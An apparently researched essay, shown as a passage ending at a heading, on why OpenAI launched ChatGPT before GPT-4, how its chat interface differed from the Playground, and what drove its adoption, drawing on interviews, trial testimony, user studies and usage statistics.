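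Brockman blamed this partly on GPT-4. Whenever OpenAI has a new model, he said, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one, but the public had nothing better to compare GPT-3.5 with. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on ChatGPT, said in an interview that Willison quotes that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The service reached a million users in five days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the bets in a November 2023 Atlantic article, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, but attribute the betting pool to only one of them.

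Altman expected more users than most of his colleagues did, but not many more than the top bet. In January 2023 he said he would have predicted "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything", which means roughly 100,000 users in those five days.

Meta's failure with a chatbot called Galactica may also have lowered expectations. Meta withdrew it shortly before ChatGPT's launch because it produced inaccurate information. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* quotes a post from a year later in which Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, recalled the withdrawal and insisted that OpenAI had meant the phrase "low-key research preview" seriously. On the same day, Brockman posted that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

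These low expectations make it harder to believe that the launch was mainly meant to prepare the public. Few people would have got used to chatting with an AI if the product had attracted as little attention as most of the staff predicted. Altman says he thought it would do well, so preparing the public may have been his reason but not the company's.

### How the weaker model eased the load

The number of computers a chat service needs depends on how many messages people send and how much computing each reply takes. A weaker model can attract fewer messages and use less computing per reply. If GPT-4 had attracted twice as many messages as the weaker model, for example, and each reply had taken three times as much computing, OpenAI would have needed six times as many computers.

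In a Stratechery interview, Altman agreed that GPT-3.5 had helped because it was cheaper to run, but he put more emphasis on the number of users. ChatGPT was already hard to keep running, and he thought that with GPT-4 it would have been "a mega, mega viral moment". He considered slightly lower demand really important because OpenAI was still small and had to build the staff and corporate structure of a large company within about six months.

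Brockman's description of what broke supports Altman's emphasis. One of the main bottlenecks was the login system, which has to check every visitor's account whichever model answers. Having fewer visitors relieved this bottleneck, but a cheaper model would not have. OpenAI had also launched with inefficient versions of the low-level programs that run the model's calculations on its chips. Its researchers already had faster versions, and engineers hurried to move these into the public service.

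Cost also mattered, because OpenAI could hardly have afforded to give away a much more expensive model on the same scale as ChatGPT. Altman put ChatGPT's computing cost at a few cents per interaction, and Kahn estimates that the total probably reached many millions of dollars a month as the service grew. Documents that Fortune obtained projected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 and about $416 million in spending on computing and data.

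The launch was useful practice for OpenAI, though it strained the company's systems more than Brockman had intended. OpenAI found the weak points in its login system and model-serving software before it had to offer GPT-4 to the same users.

### Gradual release as a safety argument

Altman's Turing test argument is a version of the broader idea that companies should release AI in steps so that society can adjust. He gave Stratechery a similar reason for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019: "we wanted society to come along with us". On this view, people who had spent a few months learning that a fluent chatbot could be wrong would be better prepared for a more capable one. Releasing the interface and the new model separately would also make it easier to tell which had caused a problem.

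A public release also exposes flaws that hired testers miss. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its outside experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that how it found them probably favoured risks academics and AI companies already had in mind. A million ordinary users would try many more things, in more languages and for less predictable purposes.

OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, and used records of earlier use to make it harder to trick into breaking its rules. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when it was supposed to rely only on a given text.

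Those gains cannot all be credited to ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with and OpenAI had other sources of data. OpenAI could also have collected conversations by inviting tens of thousands of people instead of opening a free service to almost anyone, although it would have learned less about how the general public used the product.

The public also had little time to adjust. Altman expected GPT-4 to follow in January, which would have given people two months at most. Microsoft's Bing search engine was already using GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced the model. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI #16* that even before that, someone at Microsoft had tested an early version in India without the safety board's approval. Launching the chat interface first did not by itself guarantee a careful release of GPT-4.

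### The effect on rivals

Critics of the launch worry more about how other AI companies will respond than about harm to ChatGPT's users. If a sudden success makes competitors hurry, they may cut back their safety checks, which can raise the overall risk even if the original product is fairly harmless.

OpenAI was also concerned that a race between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. In the GPT-4 system card, it called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

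OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the risk of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait another six months. It added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet announcements, particularly when the launches made new abilities easy to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits, because OpenAI had announced ChatGPT as quietly as it could and rivals reacted anyway.

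Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023, discusses the wider reaction. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave a government or company worse off if it breaks its word. Such signals can make a promise to be careful more believable.

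Toner and her coauthors treated the GPT-4 system card as a signal of this kind, but concluded that ChatGPT had drowned it out. Competitors had tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" for faster approval. The paper compared this with the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. It praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. By waiting, Anthropic avoided adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

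The paper also partly defended OpenAI, noting that customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely, which was presumably why the company had not published safety tests for ChatGPT as detailed as those for GPT-4. This is a reasonable argument about what the model could do, but it leaves out how many more people would use it, and for what, once it was free and easy to talk to.

It is hard to say how much of the race resulted from releasing the interface early. A GPT-4 chatbot in January or March 2023 would also have alarmed Google, perhaps more, since the model was better. Compared with that plan, the separate launch mainly started the race a few months sooner. Altman's argument addresses only this comparison. The critics are comparing the launch with holding back both products, and by that standard it did much more to speed up competitors.

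If a competitor was about to release a good chatbot, waiting might have delayed the race only briefly. But launching first for that reason is still racing, so the New York Times explanation makes it harder to defend the launch mainly as a safety measure.

### Staff and directors who did not know

The launch was so low-key that many employees who had not worked on it, including people in safety functions, did not realise it had happened, according to the Atlantic passage that Willison quotes. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, helped build ChatGPT, but the other employees' unawareness suggests that the company did not treat the launch as something its whole safety staff needed to prepare for. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was describing several years and not this launch in particular.

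The board did not know either, according to several former members. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave this as one example of Altman withholding information from the directors, who removed him in November 2023. He returned within days. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

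Toner repeated the claim under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In a video deposition covered by the Daily Journal, Toner said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

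Shivon Zilis, a third former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, they presumably raised this concern after the launch.

None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Still, their accounts agree on the main point, and Altman did not mention consulting the board when he described the decision to Stratechery. He answered "I believe so" when asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

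In OpenAI's defence, a research preview of a model closely related to ones already on sale may not have seemed important enough to take to the board. Almost nobody involved expected it to transform the company. The directors objected that they could not do their job of overseeing OpenAI if its executives alone decided what was important enough to mention.

The dispute over *Decoding Intentions* came later. Toner says that the paper enraged Altman and that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She also says the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. After leaving the board, she denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). Brockman blames the crisis on personal tensions and told Stratechery that he saw no direct causal link between it and ChatGPT's unexpected success.

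The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court was not deciding whether OpenAI should have consulted its board about ChatGPT or launched it before GPT-4.

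## What did the chat product add to the model?

OpenAI built ChatGPT by adding simple parts around its dialogue-tuned model, several of which already existed in some form in the Playground. These parts took over work that GPT-3's users had done by hand, such as writing a prompt that would produce an answer, keeping a record of the conversation and tracking their spending.

### A free page with one box

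Quick sign-up was the least new part of ChatGPT, since the API already offered it and ChatGPT required an account too. The bigger difference came after users logged in. The Playground was built for developers and offered a choice of models and settings such as temperature. ChatGPT had one model and a box to type in, so a newcomer didn't need to know what a prompt or a temperature setting was. In his launch thread, which Willison reproduces, Sam Altman summed up the idea as "talk to the computer".

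ChatGPT was free during the research preview. API customers pay for every request, including badly worded ones and ones sent out of curiosity, but ChatGPT users didn't have to consider whether a question was worth the money. OpenAI wanted feedback in return, so users could report bad answers and content filter mistakes on the page itself, and a feedback contest let them compete for up to $500 in API credits.

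### One request, three ways

GPT-3 could be "coaxed" into doing tasks with carefully engineered prompts, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT as the API's default. To show what happened without the coaxing, OpenAI gave GPT-3 this request:

> Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.

When asked for an explanation, GPT-3 instead wrote four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation of the text, because such a request could easily come from a list of exercises.

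To get an explanation from a base model, the user has to write the start of a document in which an explanation comes next. A made-up example:

> The six-year-olds asked their teacher how people got to the moon. She told them in a few short sentences, using only words they knew: "A long time ago,

The open quotation mark makes the model very likely to continue the teacher's explanation. The user also has to set a stopping point, or the model may go on to write the children's next question.

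Another method was to supply worked examples. OpenAI's standard prompt for answering questions contained five factual questions, such as who was president in 1955, each followed by its answer. The user added a sixth question, and the model filled in the answer. Kevin Lacker, who reproduced the prompt in the 2020 blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, explained that it was meant to show GPT-3 the format, not to give it information.

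A ChatGPT user can type the moon-landing request as it stands and expect an explanation. The chat page is only part of the reason, since InstructGPT also answered the bare request, with a reply that began "People went to the moon". OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. By November 2022, someone using the newest models in the Playground no longer needed the teacher and the five examples, but the Playground still presented the answer as a continuation of the user's own text.

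Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, an essay written three years after the launch, argues that ChatGPT turned the prompt from a piece of writing to finish into a question to answer, although the underlying process had not changed. The training had changed, but the model still works by completing a document, which software now lays out for it. When OpenAI opened its chat model to developers in March 2023, it explained that the separate messages still reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words.

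Developers soon moved to the same format. By July 2023, four months after its introduction, the chat version of the API accounted for 97% of the API's GPT usage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI said the format could handle the vast majority of earlier uses as well as conversation. The chat model was also much cheaper than its predecessors, so the figure is weak evidence that developers preferred the format itself.

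### How the page appears to remember

People often want to change an answer after seeing it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why does the chat completions endpoint not use a session ID?*, a developer wanted bloggers to be able to ask for a post title, then a shorter one, then one that also rhymed. They had expected OpenAI to remember each conversation, and asked whether their program really had to send a list of messages instead.

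It did, for the same reason that Jason Rohrer's software had to resend conversations to GPT-3: the model keeps nothing between replies. A request to "make it rhyme too" means nothing alone. To get the rhyming title, the program has to send:

- the blog post and the request for a title
- the model's first title
- the request for a shorter one
- the model's second title
- the request for a rhyme.

The model processes all of this and produces the next message. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a current guide for developers, still describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the program resends the first two lines with the third so that the model can respond to the joke and not just to the word "Orange". Developers can now let OpenAI store the conversation for them, but they still pay for the earlier text with each new request.

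ChatGPT's software resends the earlier messages for the user, so the chatbot seems to remember them. This lets people start with a poor question and add details later. In one sample from OpenAI's launch post, a user pastes in code and asks how to fix it without explaining what it should do. ChatGPT asks for more information. The user adds that an error never surfaces and that something may be wrong with the channel, a part of the program that passes data between tasks. ChatGPT then suggests that the program never closes the channel.

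The user got a specific suggestion, to close a channel in the code, without having to work out in advance what the model needed to know. The suggestion was doubtful, though, because the pasted code already contained an instruction to do that.

### What ten turns cost

Resending makes long conversations expensive. Suppose, as an illustration, that each turn (a question and its answer) adds 400 tokens, or about 300 English words. The model processes 400 tokens in the first turn, 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third. After n turns, the total is

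400 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 400 × n(n + 1)/2.

For ten turns this comes to 400 × 55 = 22,000 tokens, although the finished conversation contains only 4,000.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives text-davinci-003's price as $20 per million tokens. In March 2023 OpenAI priced the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, at a tenth of that, or $2 per million. At those prices, the imaginary conversation would cost a developer:

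| Turns | Tokens processed | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $0.008 | $0.0008 |
| 5 | 6,000 | $0.12 | $0.012 |
| 10 | 22,000 | $0.44 | $0.044 |

The tenth turn alone costs eight cents at the older price, ten times as much as the first. The formula holds for only about ten turns with text-davinci-003, which accepted at most 4,097 tokens per request according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. After that, the software has to drop or shorten the earlier text, so each further turn also costs about eight cents.

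These prices indicate what an outside company would have had to pay OpenAI to offer a similar service, not what the service cost OpenAI. A million ten-turn conversations would have cost the company $440,000 at text-davinci-003's price and $44,000 at gpt-3.5-turbo's. During ChatGPT's first three months, a comparable model was available only at the higher price. OpenAI says it cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% between December and March, so its own costs were also much higher at first.

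Users of Rohrer's Project December had paid for every GPT-3 reply, so they had a reason to stop talking. Free access to ChatGPT made follow-up questions more useful, because people could keep correcting and refining an answer without paying for each reply.

### Refusals, corrections and screenshots

GPT-3 rarely rejected a question. When Lacker asked how many eyes a foot has, it answered two, and when he asked who was president of the United States in 1700, it answered William Penn. All five examples in the standard prompt paired a sensible question with a confident answer, so inventing an answer fitted the pattern. Other users got better results by adding examples of how to respond to nonsense.

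OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to challenge false premises, so newcomers did not have to find or write a prompt that made it do so. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some requests and added a separate filter to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Previously, developers had to arrange such safeguards for their own applications. OpenAI warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content.

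A model's ability to admit mistakes is useful mainly in a conversation, where the user can object and ask for another attempt. Rewording a question also helped, because ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then answer correctly after a small change. But the user still had to notice that something was wrong, and a model that concedes easily may also concede when it was right.

Chat answers were also easy to share. Someone who has never used the product can understand a screenshot of a question and its answer, whereas a long prompt full of examples needs explaining. In an interview that Willison quotes, John Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after the launch. This doesn't establish how much any of these features contributed to adoption.

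### Does the chat form mislead people?

A chat page can make a model easier to use, but it may also lead people to overestimate the model. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, which is people's tendency to assume that a system that uses ordinary language has more complicated processes and abilities than it does. The effect is named after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that used simple rules to turn users' words into follow-up questions. The paper acknowledges that ChatGPT is far more sophisticated than ELIZA, but maintains that the plain meaning of its replies can still mislead people about how it works and what it can do.

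Many people attribute intelligence and consciousness to chatbots. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Even so, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as conscious. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

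Everyone in that study used a chat, so it cannot show how people would have rated the same model without one. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, researchers varied the chatbot's style. Some participants used a version with a robot symbol and a factual tone, while others used one with a name, a human symbol and a warmer, more informal tone. Participants found the second version more humanlike, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious, and it did not increase trust everywhere. Friendly styling evidently matters less than critics might fear, though the conversation itself could still have a large effect.

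*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of presenting the same information in different forms, in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short texts on general knowledge, half of which contained errors, as a static encyclopedia entry, as an answer that a chatbot appeared to type out, or as speech from a voice assistant. They rated how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being on a seven-point scale, and in the first experiment the typed answers averaged 3.7 and the encyclopedia 2.5. People were also worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts in the chat form, but for typed chat this difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

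*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a similar pattern with 405 participants in Poland. False health claims seemed more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an online article, so the cause may be the conversational layout and not the AI label. The study used only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Participants in both this study and Anderl's only read or watched the answers, and could not ask follow-up questions that might have exposed a mistake.

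Studies of people using chat systems give mixed results:

- *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared two ways of explaining software that detects attacks on drones. A measure of how well people held to their own correct judgement was 0.29 with a dashboard and 0.11 with a chat interface. People rated the chat slightly more helpful, but they were no more accurate with it.
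- In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people generally found the chat interface more useful than a graphical one, yet had no more confidence in it. They worried about not being able to see what an answer was based on.
- *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared five days of friendly chatting with five days of keeping a journal. After the chats, people rated AI's ability to understand their emotions and needs at 68 instead of 52, but their trust in it was unchanged.

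Asking people whether they trust a chatbot may therefore fail to reveal the problem. They can say they would not rely on it and still give up a correct judgement when its answer differs, or sense an intelligent being behind a text and overlook the text's errors. The effects on error detection are modest, and none of these studies compares ChatGPT with the same model in the Playground, the most important comparison for judging OpenAI's choice.

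A company can also influence what users believe about a chat product by how it describes the product, even if it keeps the chat format. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed participants short videos that described language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a follow-up, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

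The main reply to the objection is that people already ask for help through dialogue. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research that found non-experts bring expectations from human conversation when they write prompts. They already know that they can ask again, complain or request something shorter, so a chat page needs almost no instructions. But they also bring assumptions about the other speaker. A person who remembers what you said and apologises for a mistake has usually understood you, whereas ChatGPT can remember because earlier messages are resent to the model with each new one, and can apologise because of its training.

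*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that interfaces should resist the humanlike metaphor, and notes that Anthropic's chatbot Claude displays its warning about mistakes in the smallest type on the page. Returning to a document-completion interface would not stop models from seeming human, because GPT-3 could seem human too. Lacker tested it with a prompt made of typed questions and answers, and wrote that ten years earlier he would have assumed a human was replying. A document-completion interface would mostly have kept out people who did not know how to write prompts.

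## Did the packaging or the model drive adoption?

ChatGPT combined a newly tuned model with a free chat page, so its popularity alone cannot show which mattered more. It helps a little to compare ChatGPT with products that had a similar model but no such page, or a similar page but a different model. The best-known figures for ChatGPT's popularity come from different sources and count different things, so they are worth checking first.

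### The first two months

On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. People needed an account to use it, so he was presumably counting sign-ups. There is little reason to doubt the number, because OpenAI could read it from its own records, but it doesn't measure how many of those people came back.

The more famous figure, 100 million users in two months, comes from a research note by the bank UBS, which Reuters reported on 1 February 2023. UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people had used ChatGPT in January, with about 13 million visiting on an average day. They relied on SimilarWeb, which, as Willison explains, estimates website traffic from data that some browser extensions collect.

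At about the same time, two people who knew OpenAI's own figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, much lower than the estimate. Willison considered these figures much more reliable. SimilarWeb measures visits to the website, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who left without creating an account, or who found only a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, could count as a visitor without ever having used the product.

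The larger number still became the accepted one. Ben Thompson repeated it as fact in March 2023, in Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, and called it the fastest growth of any consumer app. Even the lower figure would mean that ChatGPT grew thirtyfold in the eight weeks after its first million users, so its rapid growth needs explaining either way.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

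OpenAI announced most of the later figures itself. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an AFP news agency story, covers the February and July 2026 figures, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* covers the latest. The table also includes an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks phone apps, reported in BTW Media's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly app users*.

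| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million | Users since launch | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users | UBS, from SimilarWeb data |
| Early February 2023 | Over 30 million | Users, period not given | New York Times sources |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
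| July 2025 | Over 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Over 1 billion | Monthly users of the phone app | Sensor Tower |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Active users of all OpenAI's products | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

The last few rows show an odd jump in growth. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported from internal data that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users at the end of July, a target OpenAI had meant to hit by the end of 2025. ChatGPT had therefore grown by about 20 million users a month since February. OpenAI then reported another 200 million in two months. Students returning to school might account for some of this, and so might a change in what OpenAI counts. Its July figure included Codex, a programming product, and described users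 only as "active", not as weekly users.

OpenAI's weekly count is also a count of accounts and browsers, which don't correspond exactly to people. Radar Digital describes a social media debate that restarted on 4 December 2026 over a footnote in a study OpenAI had published the year before. According to the footnote, OpenAI identifies logged-in users by their login and everyone else by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. A person with separate work and private accounts counts twice. So does someone who, without logging in, uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop or returns after deleting their cookies.

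The researchers had acknowledged the problem, and there is no evidence that OpenAI inflated the number on purpose. But nobody outside the company knows how many duplicates the number includes, or when OpenAI began counting logged-out users. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, about 900 million people would remain.

Outside measurements also have problems. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that traffic to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while OpenAI's count of weekly users roughly tripled. Many people had probably moved to the phone app, which SimilarWeb's website data don't cover. A poll avoids these problems by counting people, however they reach the service. In Epoch AI's poll, about 35% of registered US voters said they had used ChatGPT in the previous week. Respondents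 can misremember, but a share that high makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's reported audience is mostly a counting error.

Comparisons with earlier products are less useful. AFP wrote that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Six years is right counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and eight and a half is right counting from its launch at Harvard in 2004. Far more people had smartphones and internet access in 2022 than in 2004 or 2006, so a new product could spread faster without being better.

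By the end of 2026, OpenAI was playing down its user count. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Greg Brockman told staff to put revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study with the footnote, is also the best source on what people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's economists wrote it with Harvard economist David Deming. It tracks the consumer product's growth from launch until July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it.

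To find out what people were asking for, the researchers randomly sampled about 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a DeepLearning.AI summary. The messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. Automated tools sorted the messages, and no researcher read them.

Three kinds of use made up nearly 80% of the total:

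- practical guidance, 28.3%
- writing, 28.1%
- looking for information, 21.3%.

Programming and personal reflection were small by comparison. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages in the same data as requests for information or advice, 40% as requests for the model to produce something or complete a task, and 11% as neither. Early users were mostly male, but by July 2025 slightly more than half of users with typically masculine or feminine names had feminine ones.

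These results fit the idea that ease of use mattered, because ChatGPT had spread well beyond the programmers who could have used the Playground, and most people wanted help with ordinary tasks. But people also need reasonably good answers for those tasks, and the researchers didn't compare ChatGPT with another product. They classified messages only from May 2024 onwards, a year and a half after the launch, so their categories cannot explain the first surge in use.

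*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI used a 0.1% sample of people who had opened accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, excluding minors, banned users and people who sent no messages in their first 28 days.

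The second result is less impressive than it sounds because OpenAI counted how many of 53 kinds of task a person had ever tried, so the number could only go up. Someone who translated one sentence in March and never did it again still counted as having broadened their use. The data stop at the end of May, so the six-month result must come from the earliest accounts in the sample.

The increase in messages is better evidence that people found ChatGPT worth keeping. But it doesn't show how much was due to the model and how much to the product, because OpenAI was changing both during those months. In its summary of the 2025 study, OpenAI attributed a similar rise to improved models and to people discovering new uses, but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

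In the 2026 data, the number of users also grew by a larger percentage in Africa and Asia than elsewhere, and in less developed countries than in richer ones. OpenAI mentions its free and low-cost plans when discussing this growth. Price probably mattered there, although percentage growth is also fast when a country starts with few users.

### Similar models without the chat page

The API and the Playground offer the closest comparison to ChatGPT with roughly the same model. Developers could use a supervised GPT-3.5 model there from March 2022, but for more than eight months it caused no public excitement. This suggests that a capable model was not enough by itself to drive adoption.

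In October 2022, Nat Friedman, a former head of the programming site GitHub, told Stratechery that he had expected a wave of new products after he left the company, but "there kind of wasn't". Researchers had produced many new abilities that nobody had turned into products, which he called a capability overhang. He thought start-ups were imitating OpenAI by behaving like research labs, where people gain status from publications and citations rather than customers.

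This supports the packaging explanation, but several other things differed too. ChatGPT's model had extra training for dialogue, developers had to pay for the API, and OpenAI's rules had kept general chatbots off the market for most of the period. The Playground therefore shows that a capable model could be publicly available for months without becoming popular, but not that a free chat page would have made that model a success.

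In March 2023, OpenAI began selling developers access to ChatGPT's own model. Any company could then put nearly the same chatbot on a nearly identical page, and many did, but no standalone copy came close to ChatGPT's audience. This suggests that neither the model nor the page layout fully explains ChatGPT's adoption, since the copies had both. They lacked ChatGPT's name and its three-month head start. They also had to pay OpenAI for every reply, so most charged users or limited how much users could ask.

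### Chatbots from Meta and Google

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot on a public web page, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-3 model, and could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. It never became popular, and journalists found soon after its release that it insulted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and repeated conspiracy theories.

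BlenderBot is probably the best evidence that a free chat page was not enough to guarantee success. It ran on OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, which was already two years old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models were newer and had much more training on human preferences. According to the Washington Post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different explanation at a forum in January 2023, saying, "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe." But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse requests, and people complained about that without losing interest. Meta's poor public reputation and BlenderBot's restriction to one country may also have hurt it.

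Galactica, which Meta released on 15 November 2022 and took offline two days later, is a weaker comparison. Meta built it for scientists, and its page advertised writing articles and summarising research rather than conversation. Critics objected that it produced convincing nonsense with invented references. ChatGPT also invented references, but OpenAI had presented it as a general research preview and listed its errors in the launch post, whereas Meta had advertised Galactica for work that depends on accuracy. A product's description is part of its packaging, and here it may have mattered more than the difference between the models.

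Google had a dialogue model, LaMDA, but let very few people use it. In August 2022 it began inviting small groups in the United States to try an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app had three demonstrations, one of which would talk only about dogs. Access was so restricted that the app's low use is almost no evidence of LaMDA's quality. Google's case does show that having a conversational model was not enough to make a company launch a popular chatbot. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's managers explained that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because a mistake could do more damage to its reputation.

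### Better models inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 is an imperfect test of whether the model drove adoption. The chat page stayed the same, but only people who paid $20 a month could use GPT-4, so the price changed along with the model. Free users, who were the great majority, stayed on GPT-3.5. Even in July 2025, ChatGPT had about 35 million consumer subscribers, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 5% of its weekly users.

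ChatGPT's growth didn't closely follow its model releases. SimilarWeb estimated that visits to the website fell by almost 10% in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, perhaps because students were on holiday. By November, OpenAI was reporting 100 million weekly users, most of them still using a version of GPT-3.5. ChatGPT kept growing even though free users could get something better elsewhere. Microsoft's Bing offered GPT-4 at no charge, and in July Anthropic opened a free version of its chatbot Claude to people in the United States and Britain.

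In May 2024 OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, a much better model than GPT-3.5, and by August ChatGPT had twice as many users as the previous November. This suggests that the better model drove adoption, but OpenAI had also begun letting people use ChatGPT without an account in April, so some of the new users may have been people who had never wanted to sign up.

The clearest jump in adoption came from a much better image generator, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT at the end of March 2025. Users filled social media with pictures of themselves in the style of Japanese animated films. Altman wrote on 31 March that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the previous hour, as many as in its first five days. The generator was a technical advance, but it also reached hundreds of millions of people through a page they already used and made pictures they wanted to show their friends.

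A change in August 2025 affected the packaging more than the models. OpenAI already had reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but users usually had to select them. GPT-5 came with software that could choose this mode automatically. Altman said shortly afterwards that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the $20 plan. People had left better models unused because they didn't know which one to choose or didn't care to choose. These figures don't show that the change brought in new users, however.

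### GPT-4 in Bing

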